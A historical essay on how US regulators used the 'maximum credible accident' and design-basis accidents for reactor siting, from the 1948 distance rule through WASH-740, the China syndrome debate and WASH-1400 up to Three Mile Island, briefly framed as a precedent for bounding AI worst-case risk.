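# The nuclear "maximum credible accident" as a precedent for AI worst-case safety

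## Designing against one worst accident, 1947–1962

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) used the "maximum credible accident" to judge reactor sites in the 1950s and early 1960s. The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation. A company that wanted to build a reactor described the worst accident its engineers thought believable, calculated the radiation dose that people nearby would receive, and compared that dose with a reference value. Regulators renamed the idea the "design-basis accident" in the later 1960s and still use it. The AEC's engineers had to approve reactors before the technology had run long enough to show how often accidents happened, and people trying to bound the worst that an advanced AI system could do are in a similar position.

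A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. The fragments, called fission products, are intensely radioactive and build up in the fuel. They are the source of nearly all the harm a reactor accident can do to the public. Control rods can stop the splitting within seconds, but the fission products keep decaying and giving off heat. In a reactor with a thermal power of 1,000 megawatts, this decay produces about 60 megawatts just after shutdown and under 10 megawatts a day later. Water has to carry that heat away. If the water drains out and nothing replaces it, the fuel melts and releases its fission products.

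Three barriers are meant to keep a reactor's radioactive material from escaping. *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962), an AEC document better known as TID-14844, describes them from the inside out: the cladding, a metal can around the fuel; the primary system, the vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water; and the containment, an airtight building around both. Engineers call this defence in depth, the use of several different lines of protection, each meant to make up for the weaknesses of the others. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the AEC's panel of outside experts, wanted it as a condition of approval. *Site Criteria for Nuclear Reactors* (Silverman, 1960), written by the committee's chairman, asked for at least three independent physical barriers unless an applicant could show that the reactor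 could not breach a smaller number.

Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, follows three questions through the history of reactor safety in *Safe Enough?* (2021): what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? AEC engineers could study what might go wrong by going through a plant piece by piece, and how bad it would be by using physics and meteorology. But they had little more to go on for likelihood than a shared conviction that a major accident was very improbable. DiNunno and colleagues wrote that nobody could yet quantify all the factors that mattered, or predict with confidence how often safety equipment would malfunction. They quoted WASH-740, a 1957 AEC study in which some experts had declined to express the likelihood as a number.

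Deterministic design developed in response to this gap. Engineers choose certain accidents, assume pessimistic conditions and build the plant to cope with them, without calculating how likely each accident is. They still judge likelihood when they decide which accidents are "credible" enough to analyse.

### Distance first

The earliest large reactors hardly needed such judgements, because they stood far from anyone. The reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium for weapons and had no containment buildings. In 1947 the AEC set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee, the forerunner of the ACRS, and by 1948 the committee had a rule of thumb for the distance from a reactor to its site boundary. Mazuzan and Walker (1997) explain the rule in *Controlling the Atom*, a history they wrote for the NRC. The committee assumed that half of a reactor's fission products escaped in a cloud, and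 set the boundary where a person would receive a whole-body dose of 300 roentgens, which is extremely severe. With allowances for weather and evacuation time, the radius in miles was 0.01 times the square root of the thermal power in kilowatts. A 10-megawatt reactor needed a radius of one mile, and a plant generating 1,000 megawatts of electricity would need about seventeen.

During the 1950s, staff at General Electric, which ran Hanford for the government, tried to calculate a "probability of disaster", which the formula did not include. According to Wellock, they failed. Fault trees, the diagrams later analysts used to estimate such probabilities from the failure rates of parts, did not yet exist.

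Utilities wanted reactors near the cities that would buy the electricity, since every mile of transmission line added to the cost. General Electric's designers had already shown how to build closer to cities. They put a submarine prototype reactor at West Milton, New York, inside a large steel shell because Schenectady, Troy and Albany were only 25 to 30 miles away. Nearly every American power reactor designed afterwards had a containment structure. By 1956 the AEC had approved construction at Indian Point, 24 miles from New York City. Engineers judging such a site now estimated how much would leak from an intact containment building, rather than how far a cloud would carry if half the fission products escaped.

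### Choosing the accident

In the late 1950s the AEC approved sites one at a time, and applicants made very different assumptions about possible accidents at their plants. Industry and Congress pressed for more definite criteria, and Clifford Beck, who headed the AEC's hazards evaluation staff, tried to provide them.

According to Mazuzan and Walker, regulators faced an awkward choice. If they planned for the worst accident anyone could conceive, they would have to put reactors hundreds of miles from any town. If they assumed that enough safety equipment could deal with any accident, every site would be acceptable. Planning for the worst "credible" accident was a compromise. DiNunno and colleagues defined the maximum credible accident as one whose hazard "would not be exceeded by any other accident considered credible" during the plant's lifetime. In practice, Mazuzan and Walker write, regulators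 looked for the single equipment failure or operating error that would cause the most dangerous release.

For reactors cooled by ordinary water, the maximum credible accident became a complete break of a major pipe. The water flashes to steam and escapes, the fuel melts, and some of the fission products enter the containment. According to the short technical history *The Commercial Demand is Born*, research reactors had suggested a different worst case, a runaway power surge, but the designers of commercial plants limited how fast the chain reaction could grow, and attention moved to the loss of coolant. DiNunno and colleagues add that a pipe break requires fewer failures, since a power surge can burst the pipes only if the control mechanisms and relief valves both fail and the pressure exceeds what the pipes can bear.

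A broken pipe alone does not melt the fuel. The systems that flood or spray the core with water must also fail or prove too weak, and DiNunno and colleagues list this as a requirement. The "credible" accident therefore combined an extremely unlikely break with the failure of a safeguard. A containment failure on top of these counted as incredible, but this distinction was not based on measured probabilities.

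In *Reactor Site Criteria*, a 1960 letter to the AEC's chairman, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called the reasoning behind the assumed release "admittedly loose". The members wrote that it came mainly from their inability to convince themselves that a core could not somehow lose its coolant. They also "tacitly assumed" that the outermost barrier would hold. Steel kept warm enough should tear rather than shatter, and so should be unlikely to throw fragments through the containment wall, which left them "more confident, but not certain".

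### The siting rule and its arithmetic

In April 1962 the AEC published its siting rule, Part 100 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 100), which set three boundaries around a reactor. The first enclosed an exclusion area under the owner's control. A person standing at its edge for the first two hours of the accident was to receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid gland, which collects iodine. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose weighted for biological harm. The ACRS estimated that a person received about 4 rem from natural sources over the reproductive years.) The second enclosed the low population zone, and a person at its outer edge was to receive no more than the same doses during the whole passage of the radioactive cloud. The third, the population centre distance, was at least one and a third times as far from the reactor as the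 second, and no sizeable town could lie within it.

The 25 rem whole-body figure matched the once-in-a-lifetime emergency dose that a national radiation committee had recommended for radiation workers. DiNunno and colleagues insisted that it was a reference value for comparing sites, not an acceptable dose for the public. The 300 rem thyroid figure had no comparable source. J. A. Swartout of Oak Ridge National Laboratory argued in 1961 that the usual six-to-one ratio between thyroid and whole-body limits justified only 150 rem. Parillo, an NRC engineer, also called the 300 rem figure "somewhat arbitrary" in *Petition for rulemaking Accident Dose Criteria* (2019), a request to change the limits.

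TID-14844 shows how to get from a reactor's power to the three distances. All the noble gases in the fuel, half the iodine and 1 per cent of the solids enter the containment, about 15 per cent of the total radioactivity. Half of that iodine sticks to surfaces and half stays in the air. The building leaks 0.1 per cent of its air per day, at a constant rate, for as long as the iodine matters. Iodine-131, with a half-life of eight days, does most of the damage over the whole accident. For a reactor of 1,000 thermal megawatts the document's per-megawatt figures give these amounts, in curies (a curie is 37 billion decays per second):

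| Stage | Iodine-131, curies |
|---|---|
| In the fuel at shutdown | 25,100,000 |
| Released into the containment | 12,550,000 |
| Still airborne there | 6,275,000 |
| Leaked outside in the first two hours | 520 |
| Leaked outside over the whole accident | 72,000 |

The next step is to find how much of the leaked iodine a person downwind breathes in:

A = R·Q·P / (π·u·σy·σz)

Here A is the amount inhaled, R the breathing rate, Q the radioactivity released per megawatt, P the reactor's power and u the wind speed. The two sigmas measure how far the cloud has spread sideways and upwards, and they grow with distance. The calculation deliberately assumes unfavourable weather, with a steady wind of one metre per second blowing in one direction throughout and stable air that mixes slowly. DiNunno and colleagues expected such dispersion between 15 and 25 per cent of the time in most of the United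 States.

At 10.3 miles the cloud's spread is roughly 410 metres sideways and 72 metres upwards. Q times P is 72,000 curies, and a person breathing 20 cubic metres of air a day inhales about 0.00018 of a curie. Each curie of iodine-131 inhaled gives the thyroid about 1.48 million rem, so the dose is some 260 rem. The other iodine isotopes bring it to about 290, just under the limit, so the document puts the edge of the low population zone at 10.3 miles. Multiplying that distance by one and a third gives a population centre distance of 13.7 miles. The two-hour calculation puts the edge of the exclusion area at 0.67 miles. Under the 1948 formula the same reactor would have needed an exclusion radius of ten miles, and the containment building accounts for most of the difference.

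DiNunno and colleagues believed, with reason, that the calculated doses were too high. Pressure in the building would fall as steam condensed, slowing the leak, and by their estimate ignoring this overstated the dose five to ten times. Shifts in the wind could reduce the dose by a factor of 2 to 50, and sprays and filters by 10 to 1,000. Better weather would also lower it. They also ran the method on fifteen existing or proposed reactors to check whether it agreed with what the AEC had already approved. For Dresden, near Chicago, it gave exactly the actual exclusion distance of half a mile. Four others had smaller exclusion areas than the method called for, and two stood closer to a town than it advised. They described the results as "roughly reflecting current siting practices", which was fair, since the method was tuned to past decisions. It made those decisions consistent but could not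 show independently that they had been safe.

### What the result rests on

All those margins apply to an accident in which the containment holds. DiNunno and colleagues acknowledged that larger releases were conceivable. The total radioactivity entering the containment could in theory be six times what they assumed, and the long-lived part could be 99 times what they assumed. They wrote that the consequences would grow by "many orders of magnitude" if the containment were useless from the start.

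The document does not work that case out, but the scale can be calculated from its tables. If all the airborne iodine-131 escaped at once, the release would be about 87 times the amount assumed for the whole accident and about 12,000 times the amount assumed for the first two hours. At a leak rate of 0.1 per cent a day, only one part in 12,000 leaks out in two hours, and over the following weeks nearly all the iodine-131 decays inside the building before it can leave.

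In the formula, the inhaled amount is proportional to the release divided by the distance to the power 1.5. A release 87 times larger would therefore move the 300 rem line nearly 20 times farther out, to about 200 miles. That is well beyond the range where the formula is reliable, but it agrees with the "hundreds of miles" that made planning for the worst conceivable accident look hopeless.

The AEC included the population centre distance partly to guard against such accidents, as a precaution for cities where evacuation might be impossible. In December 1960, Silverman had proposed that a city should be far enough away that no inhabitant would receive more than 300 rem even if every barrier failed and most of the fission products escaped. The AEC instead adopted the factor of one and a third because it roughly fitted several projects already under review. By the same formula, that extra third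 of distance reduces the dose by a factor of about 1.5. Thyroid doses are not a count of deaths, so the comparison with 87 does not prove that the margin would have failed to prevent a catastrophe, but it does show that little of the margin came from any calculation of the accident it was supposed to cover.

### The argument over one accident

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) had not wanted numbers in a regulation. In its October 1960 letter, the committee warned that they would give "a false sense of positiveness", discourage applicants from bringing new ideas, and make owners less alert to faults in a site that the AEC had already approved. Beck disagreed, telling the commissioners that engineers given a standard calculation would work harder to show that their own plant could do better. The two sides compromised by calling the document a guide, and the AEC put a draft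 out for comment in February 1961.

Many of the replies appear in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Comments on Site Criteria* (1961). The most searching criticism of the basic idea came from lawyers at the University of Michigan's Atomic Energy Research Project. They doubted that anyone could identify "a maximum believable accident" with the precision the rule seemed to require. For test reactors at least, they thought smaller, more likely accidents might matter more to the choice of site. They wanted each applicant to list the credible accidents for its type of reactor. The applicant could name the worst of them, but the Commission should not base its decision on that one alone.

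Oak Ridge National Laboratory objected to a different part of the draft, the objective that even in an accident more serious than the credible one, the number of people killed "should not be catastrophic". Nobody had specified this "incredible" accident or the exposures that would be tolerable in it, Oak Ridge argued, so a designer could not know when the objective was met. The laboratory also noted that waste stores and fuel-handling buildings outside the containment could have milder but much more probable accidents, which a single worst case tends to hide. It wanted far stricter dose limits for these accidents, 0.3 rem to the whole body for a member of the public. That proposal tied the permitted harm to the accident's likelihood, which deterministic design had set aside.

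Yet Oak Ridge also called the dose ceiling for the maximum credible accident the draft's most important achievement. Consolidated Edison, the utility building Indian Point, agreed that this was its "major positive feature" but wanted the permitted dose to depend on how many people were at risk. Philip Sporn of American Electric Power saw no alternative to having experts decide conservatively which accidents were plausible and add no further margin, because licensing officials could not apply a margin against undefined contingencies. General Electric worried that reviewing every plant from scratch would become a bottleneck once reactors made up a large share of new power stations. It argued that a published standard would let a utility assess a site before paying for detailed engineering.

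These are good arguments for a fixed accident and explain its appeal. An agency could use it to reach a decision without better information. At a hearing printed in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Indemnity and Reactor Safety* (1962), Commissioner Loren Olson told Congress that firms handling fresh enriched uranium did not need federal indemnity, since the damage from a maximum credible accident at their plants did not appear to exceed what private insurers could cover. When asked what that accident would cost in dollars, Beck replied that his staff had estimated the energy released and the area it would damage but had not calculated an exact figure. None of this answers Michigan's objection. A standard accident can make decisions quicker and more even-handed whether or not it is really the worst one, and the people who praised it in 1961 were mostly praising it for that.

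The AEC moved the sample calculation out of the rule and into TID-14844, and gave more weight to engineered safety features, as the industry had asked. Oak Ridge had complained that one sentence referred to an undefined accident, so the AEC removed the sentence. Parillo notes that the 1961 objectives, including the one about catastrophic numbers of deaths, do not appear in the final rule. The AEC still acknowledged that accidents worse than the usual upper limit were "conceivable, although highly improbable", and gave this as a reason for the population centre distance.

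## The accidents the rule left out, 1957–1971

The AEC wrote its 1962 siting rule for accidents in which the containment holds. Five years earlier, researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory had worked out for the agency what might happen if the containment failed. Congress was then preparing the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government would pay for nuclear damage beyond what private insurers would cover, and its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted to know how large the damage could be. The AEC published the Brookhaven findings as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (1957), usually called WASH-740.

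The Brookhaven researchers imagined a reactor of 500 thermal megawatts, 30 miles upwind of a major city. In their worst case the coolant escaped suddenly, the emergency cooling and the containment both failed, and half the fission products reached the open air. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, says they estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. Nuclear Monitor (2007), an anti-nuclear newsletter, gives the study's upper estimate of injuries as 43,000.

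Wellock writes that the AEC polled experts on the likelihood of such an accident. It reported a probability of around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), but conceded that no one knew the true figure or ever would.

### The unpublished update

In 1964 Chet Holifield of the Joint Committee asked the AEC, almost in passing, to update WASH-740 before the Price-Anderson Act was due for renewal. In *Containing the Atom*, Walker (1992) uses the agency's files to trace what followed. Some officials hoped for lower estimates because engineers had learned a good deal since 1957. But Kenneth Downes, who ran the project at Brookhaven, saw his task as assessing the worst accident "that cannot be shown false". He assumed a reactor of 1,000 electrical megawatts, with at least five times the output of the one in WASH-740. Its core had melted, its safety equipment was not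 working and its containment had a large hole. One estimate reached 45,000 deaths. The researchers put the damage at $17 billion, and Downes said the radioactivity could cover an area the size of Pennsylvania.

These results put the AEC in an awkward position. If Brookhaven assumed that containment worked, it would find that hardly anyone outside the plant would be harmed, and Congress might ask why the industry needed government insurance. If it assumed that containment failed, opponents of nuclear power would have a frightening number to quote. John Palfrey, one of the commissioners, pointed out that it would look as if the agency thought the risk was small enough to impose on a large population but too big for the companies to bear themselves.

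Clifford Beck, who led the work for the AEC, hoped that a good estimate of the probability of an accident would put the damage it could do in perspective. He commissioned one from the Planning Research Corporation, whose analysts had data from about 1,500 reactor-years of operation across various types of reactor. They were 95 per cent certain that the chance of a catastrophe was no higher than one in 500 per reactor-year.

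The ceiling of one in 500 per reactor-year comes only from the length of the accident-free record. If the true chance were that high, the odds of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe would be (1 − 1/500)^1,500, or about 5 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the ceiling is three divided by the number of accident-free reactor-years. The analysts believed the real chance was smaller, but their data could not show how much smaller. At one in 500, 1,000 reactors would have two major accidents a year on average.

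A second, "quasi-quantitative" estimate, which combined expert judgement, some failure data and block diagrams of the plant's systems, put the accident rate between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor-year. Even at the pessimistic end of that range, as Wellock puts it, a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. By the same rule of thumb, confirming 10⁻⁸ from experience would take 300 million reactor-years without an accident. The regulatory staff concluded that the estimates were useless, and it is hard to disagree. The first estimate's upper limit of one in 500 was too high to reassure anybody, and nobody could check rates as low as those in the second. The two differed by a factor of up to 20 trillion.

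In June 1965 the AEC told the Joint Committee in a two-page letter that a major accident had become less likely but that its consequences could be "substantially more" than WASH-740 had shown. The letter gave no figures. Palfrey told an anti-nuclear campaigner who asked for the new study that no new report existed. Walker thinks the secrecy did not deprive engineers of any vital insight, but he calls the decision both ill-advised and inept, because too many people already knew about the work.

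The episode does give some support to the AEC's habit of designing for chosen accidents. General Electric had spent a decade trying to model reactor failures, and its staff admitted in 1964 that they had not succeeded, according to Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC technical adviser, later explained that analysts could not be sure that they had thought of every way a plant might fail, that their models matched real failures, or that they had adequate failure rates. An engineer can add a wide margin or another barrier without knowing any of this. The chairman of the ACRS had told Congress in 1956 that whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment", a remark that Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, trace to limited operating experience. That judgement depended, however, on each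 barrier surviving whatever defeated the one before it.

### The China syndrome

The ACRS began to doubt that condition in 1965 because of the steel pressure vessel that holds the core. Engineers had considered a massive rupture of the vessel not credible, so they had designed nothing to cope with one. During the review of a second reactor at Dresden, a General Electric representative suggested that the containment could not survive a complete break of the vessel. The committee thought a break very unlikely and approved the plant. In November it asked the AEC for better manufacture and inspection of vessels and for designs that could survive a rupture. A spokesman for Babcock and Wilcox, which made vessels, said he believed the chance of a massive failure was already zero. By 1968 the committee saw real progress in manufacture and inspection, but less in designing for a rupture.

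A melted core raised a harder problem. In the summer of 1966 the ACRS was reviewing a third reactor at Dresden and a second at Indian Point, which at 916 electrical megawatts would be three times the size of the first. In the accident that worried the members, as Walker describes it, a large pipe breaks and the water drains away. The control rods stop the chain reaction, but the fuel still produces decay heat, initially about 7 per cent of full thermal power, or roughly 190 megawatts for the new Indian Point reactor. If the emergency core cooling system then fails, the fuel melts and collects at the bottom of the pressure vessel.

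Experts had been confident that the containment of smaller reactors would hold even if the fuel melted through the vessel. Larger cores produced more decay heat, but manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings to match, so the buildings had less room to absorb the heat and pressure. Molten fuel might now go through the vessel and the concrete floor into the ground. Engineers joked that it was heading for China, and the accident became known as the China syndrome. The fuel might also break the containment sooner if it hit water and caused a steam explosion.

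TID-14844 had assumed a melted core too, but inside a building that stayed almost airtight. It treated the condition of the building separately from the condition of the fuel. Suppose, for illustration, that the emergency cooling and the containment each fail once in a thousand times when needed. Both would fail together once in a million times if the failures were independent, but once in a thousand times if a melted core always broke the containment, in which case the building would add no protection against that accident.

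Neither manufacturer could guarantee that its plant would contain a molten core. Westinghouse offered to put a water-cooled "core catcher" under the Indian Point vessel but did not consider it proven. General Electric offered more emergency cooling. The ACRS approved both plants with improved cooling systems and drafted a letter urging the AEC to find ways for a reactor to withstand a melted core even if that cooling failed. The commissioners, afraid of alarming the public, asked the committee to withhold the letter and promised a task force instead.

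In October 1966, the month the AEC set up the task force, some fuel melted in the Fermi reactor in Michigan because two pieces of zirconium had come loose and blocked the flow of coolant. The builders had installed the pieces to spread out molten fuel in an accident, and had left them off the construction drawings. Part of a safeguard had therefore caused the kind of accident it was meant to control, though the damage was limited and a small reactor cooled by liquid sodium was a poor guide to the big water-cooled plants.

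### Choosing emergency cooling

Some ACRS members wanted stronger containment buildings and diverse, independent safety systems. General Electric wanted to make the emergency cooling so reliable that containment designers could assume it would work. Robert Richards, one of its executives, dismissed the AEC's "almost mystical belief" in containment and argued that studying a range of accidents and their probabilities would buy more safety for the money. The company also warned, presciently in Wellock's view, that the AEC's chosen accidents overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious ones. Beck replied that General Electric did not see the value of lines of defence "which differ in nature and in objective". Extra pumps, for example, protect against a broken pump but are no help once the core has melted.

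The task force chose emergency cooling. Its chairman was William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and six of the other eleven members came from industry. Their report, published in October 1967, was the first official public acknowledgement that a loss-of-coolant accident could breach the containment. They thought designers could rely on the existing cooling systems, and they recommended higher standards for pipes, pumps and valves. They proposed only a "small-scale, tempered effort" on designs that might survive a molten core. They also conceded that "we can not prove the impossibility of severe accidents".

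The practical case for this was that nobody had a proven way to hold a molten core, and a core that stays under water does not melt. But the evidence that the cooling would work was weak. Ergen told the ACRS that the report might be too optimistic, given the task force's membership, and he and a minority of his colleagues considered dissenting because many of the conclusions were judgements rather than facts. The regulatory staff thought the test data inadequate. The task force had also given little attention to the zirconium tubes around the fuel, which can react with steam well below their melting point. The reaction gives off heat and hydrogen and leaves the tubes brittle, so they may shatter and block the cooling water.

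The AEC then moved its research money from the behaviour of molten cores to tests of emergency cooling. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, saw no need to study extreme accidents, because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur". The decision to rely on cooling therefore reduced the chance of learning what would happen if the cooling failed. By 1971, cooling tests on a scaled-down core had suggested that much of the emergency water might run out through the broken pipe.

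The same shift shows in the AEC's General Design Criteria, the basic requirements for every plant:

| | 1965 draft | 1967 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Number of criteria | About two dozen | 70 |
| Containment, if emergency cooling fails | Must not be breached | Must have a "substantial margin" |
| Systems that must still work after any single failure | Reactor protection and control rods | Also electric power, decay heat removal, and core and containment cooling |

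Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, wrote that engineers had until then counted on the containment to keep the consequences of even the worst accident at zero. Now they had to argue that a severe accident was possible but so improbable that reactors still counted as safe. In his words, reactor safety became "'probabilistic,' not 'deterministic'". He exaggerated the earlier position, since the siting rule allowed for doses of up to 25 rem. But he was right that the argument had changed, and the AEC now depended on a probability it had no way to calculate.

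During these years, the "maximum credible accident" became known as the "design-basis accident." Bartel treats the two terms as names for the same concept, and the engineering hardly changed. Designers still assumed a broken pipe and built the plant to cope with it. The timing suggests that the old name had become uncomfortable because it implied that no worse accident was credible, and by October 1967 the AEC had published a description of one. "Design-basis" means only that engineers built the plant to withstand the accident. It allows for others, which regulators came to call beyond-design-basis accidents, without implying that they are too unlikely to matter.

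F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, objected in 1967 that picking such accidents was arbitrary under either name. He proposed a curve that would set the largest tolerable release of iodine-131 for each level of probability, with stricter treatment of the biggest accidents. Engineers would need to know how probable each accident was to use the curve.

### When the shutdown fails

The first beyond-design-basis accident to get serious attention was a reactor's failure to shut down after an ordinary fault. Now and then a plant loses its feedwater or has a similar fault, and the control rods drop in to shut down the reactor, which engineers call a scram. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the ACRS, asked what would happen if the rods stayed out. He argued that the industry had placed "the entire burden of protecting the public" on the shutdown system by leaving the China syndrome unsolved.

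Wellock reports his arithmetic. Each plant has about one such upset a year, and a scram fails about once in a thousand demands. If the country built 1,000 reactors, then:

1,000 reactors × 1 demand a year × 1/1,000 = 1 failed shutdown a year

By Epler's figure, a failed shutdown was far from incredible. That did not imply a disaster every year, because a failed shutdown would not necessarily melt the core. General Electric put the chance of a failed shutdown at 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, or about one in 400 trillion. If that was a chance per demand, as Epler's figure was, the same 1,000 reactors would have one failed shutdown about every 400 billion years.

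Much of the dispute was about common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards at once. Multiplying the failure rates of independent parts easily produces tiny probabilities. If five relays each fail independently once in a thousand demands, all five will fail together once in 10¹⁵ demands. But if a fire or a manufacturing fault disables all five once in 10,000 demands, the system will fail at least that often, however many relays the designer adds. Epler allowed for such events and had an example from a West German reactor, where a shared defect had disabled the scram relays. The 1967 criteria offered little protection against this, since a plant that can survive any single failure can still lose a safeguard and all its backups to a fault they share.

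Hanauer called General Electric's number "nonsense" and told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave estimates between one in 100 and one in 10,000, so Epler's was in the middle of the range. All four reactor manufacturers still maintained that the accident was not credible.

The argument lasted another fifteen years. During that time, the AEC's staff wrote down an informal numerical goal for the first time: no more than one chance in a million of a major accident, and no more than one in ten million from any single type of accident. They had no way to show that a plant met it. By the three-over-years rule, confirming the second figure directly would take 30 million reactor-years without such an accident, or 30,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 reactors.

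### Class 9

In January 1970 President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act, which required federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their decisions. For these assessments, the AEC sorted reactor accidents into nine classes. It left out Class 9, the most severe accidents, which exceeded the plant's design basis. It judged their probability to be one in a hundred million per reactor-year, and therefore not credible.

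Every review has to leave out some accidents. Bartel's example is a meteor hitting a plant, which is possible but which no regulator would treat as a credible start to an accident. A melted core was different, because the ACRS had been worrying about one since 1966. The 10⁻⁸ figure was also weak by the AEC's own standards. It was the pessimistic end of the range that the agency's regulatory staff had found useless in 1965, and it was 200,000 times lower than the upper limit that the operating record could support that year. It was also hard to reconcile with Epler's position in the dispute over shutdowns. If he was right that each reactor would have a failed shutdown about once in 1,000 years, the figure could hold only if no more than one failed shutdown in 100,000 led to a major accident.

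The new Environmental Protection Agency, which regulated many kinds of hazard and was interested in measuring risk, pressed the AEC to support the figure with more than judgement. In 1971 a federal appeals court, ruling on the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, ordered the AEC to consider a broader range of hazards in its environmental reviews. Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska had meanwhile asked for the suppressed update of WASH-740. The AEC refused but promised a new study, this time with probabilities. It planned to assign the work to a few staff members with a budget of about $200,000, but they were busy with dozens of licence applications. In December 1971 the Joint Committee's staff were still pressing the regulators to proceed.

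## From chosen accidents to probabilities, 1972–2026

In March 1972 Stephen Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor of nuclear engineering, to plan the accident study that the AEC had promised Senator Gravel. Hanauer was still uneasy about calculating the chance of a reactor disaster. Wellock reports that he wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Rasmussen warned him that the result would lack precision. They decided to try anyway, because estimating deaths and damage without probabilities would repeat what WASH-740 had done.

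The study eventually employed nearly 60 experts and cost several million dollars. Saul Levine of the AEC managed it because Rasmussen worked only part time. The team released a draft of *The Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400, in August 1974, and the new NRC published the final version in October 1975. The study was the first full probabilistic risk assessment. The team estimated how often accidents would happen and how bad they would be by adding up the chains of failures that lead to them.

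### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a leak, and runs forward in time. It splits at each safeguard into one branch for success and one for failure. Every route through the tree is a possible accident. Its frequency is the frequency of the starting event multiplied by the probability of each branch along the way.

Whole safety systems fail too rarely for analysts to calculate the probability of failure from past cases, so they estimate it with fault trees. A fault tree starts with the failure of a system and works backwards to the pumps, valves, power supplies and human mistakes that could cause it. If any one of several faults would be enough, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate enough when the probabilities are small. If several independent faults have to happen together, the analyst multiplies them. Bell Labs created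 the method in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme. It suited reactors because pumps and valves fail often enough to leave records, which analysts could use to estimate the chance of an accident that had never happened.

An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on what the analyst includes. Suppose a plant has a small leak once in 100 reactor-years. Either of two pumps can keep the core under water, and each pump fails once in 100 demands. If the pumps fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 demands, and the core melts once in a million reactor-years. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each pump's failures have a cause that disables the other pump too, such as the same mistake in maintenance:

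Common cause: 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

Separate causes: (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.00009

Both pumps fail: 0.0005 + 0.00009 ≈ 0.0006

The pumps now fail together about six times as often. Suppose also that in one of every 1,000 leaks, the operators misread an instrument and switch off working pumps.

| What the analyst counts | Cooling fails, per leak | Core melts, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pump failures | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
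| Common causes as well | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 170,000 |
| Operator error as well | 1 in 630 | 1 in 63,000 |

### What Rasmussen's team found

The AEC's commissioners hesitated for a year before they let Rasmussen estimate both probabilities and consequences. James Ramey, the most reluctant of them, said of the study, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." Rasmussen won him over in May 1973 with rough estimates that a core melt with serious health consequences had a probability of one in a million, and that a worst case with 1,400 early deaths would happen once in 10 billion years. Wellock calls these estimates more judgement than method. Rasmussen had based them on the chance that the pressure vessel would fail, and his team had done little fault-tree work.

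The team's draft put the chance of a core melt at one in 17,000 per reactor-year, nearly 60 times what officials had expected. At that rate, 1,000 reactors would have a core melt about every 17 years, instead of every 1,000 years. Small leaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed most of the risk. The large pipe break, which the AEC had used as its maximum credible accident, contributed less than experts had thought. The team also estimated that most core melts would do less harm than many people feared.

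Small leaks matter partly because they happen more often than large breaks and partly because, as Bartel explains, they need different equipment. A large break empties the reactor quickly and the pressure collapses, so pumps that deliver a lot of water at low pressure can cover the core. During a small leak the pressure stays high, so the plant needs pumps that can force in a smaller flow against it. A plant that can survive the largest break may therefore still be vulnerable to a small one. The AEC had treated the worst credible accident as a limit on all the others. That was reasonable for the size of the radioactive release, but the same safeguards would not necessarily prevent every accident.

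This is good evidence for Rasmussen's method. Experienced people had repeated the one-in-a-million figure for two decades, and a systematic count of failures, which did not need to be exact, overturned it in little more than a year.

### Rejection and recovery

The AEC's leaders had wanted the study to reassure the public, and its executive summary compared reactor accidents with air crashes, hurricanes and other familiar dangers. Dixy Lee Ray, the agency's chairman, told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Poker odds can be calculated exactly, and insurers have long records of air crashes, but Rasmussen's figures for reactors were far less certain. A reader of the summary could easily miss that difference.

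In 1977 Representative Morris Udall complained to the NRC that the report gave a misleading impression of certainty. The agency appointed seven experts to review it under Hal Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In September 1978 the Lewis committee endorsed the report's method and found that the report had made the study of reactor safety more rational, but thought it badly understated its uncertainties. The committee doubted the weather model, called the evacuation assumptions too optimistic, and found the treatment of earthquakes, fires and human error inadequate. The report also covered only two plants, and only at full power.

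In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. The commissioners criticised the peer review and warned against using absolute values of risk uncritically. They did not rule out the method, but the *New York Times* headline was "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study".

Two months later, on 28 March, a pump failed in the secondary cooling loop at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. An unauthorised maintenance procedure had disabled the backup pumps. A relief valve opened to reduce reactor pressure and then stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than an hour. The operators, misled by their instruments, shut down pumps needed to cool the core, and part of the fuel melted.

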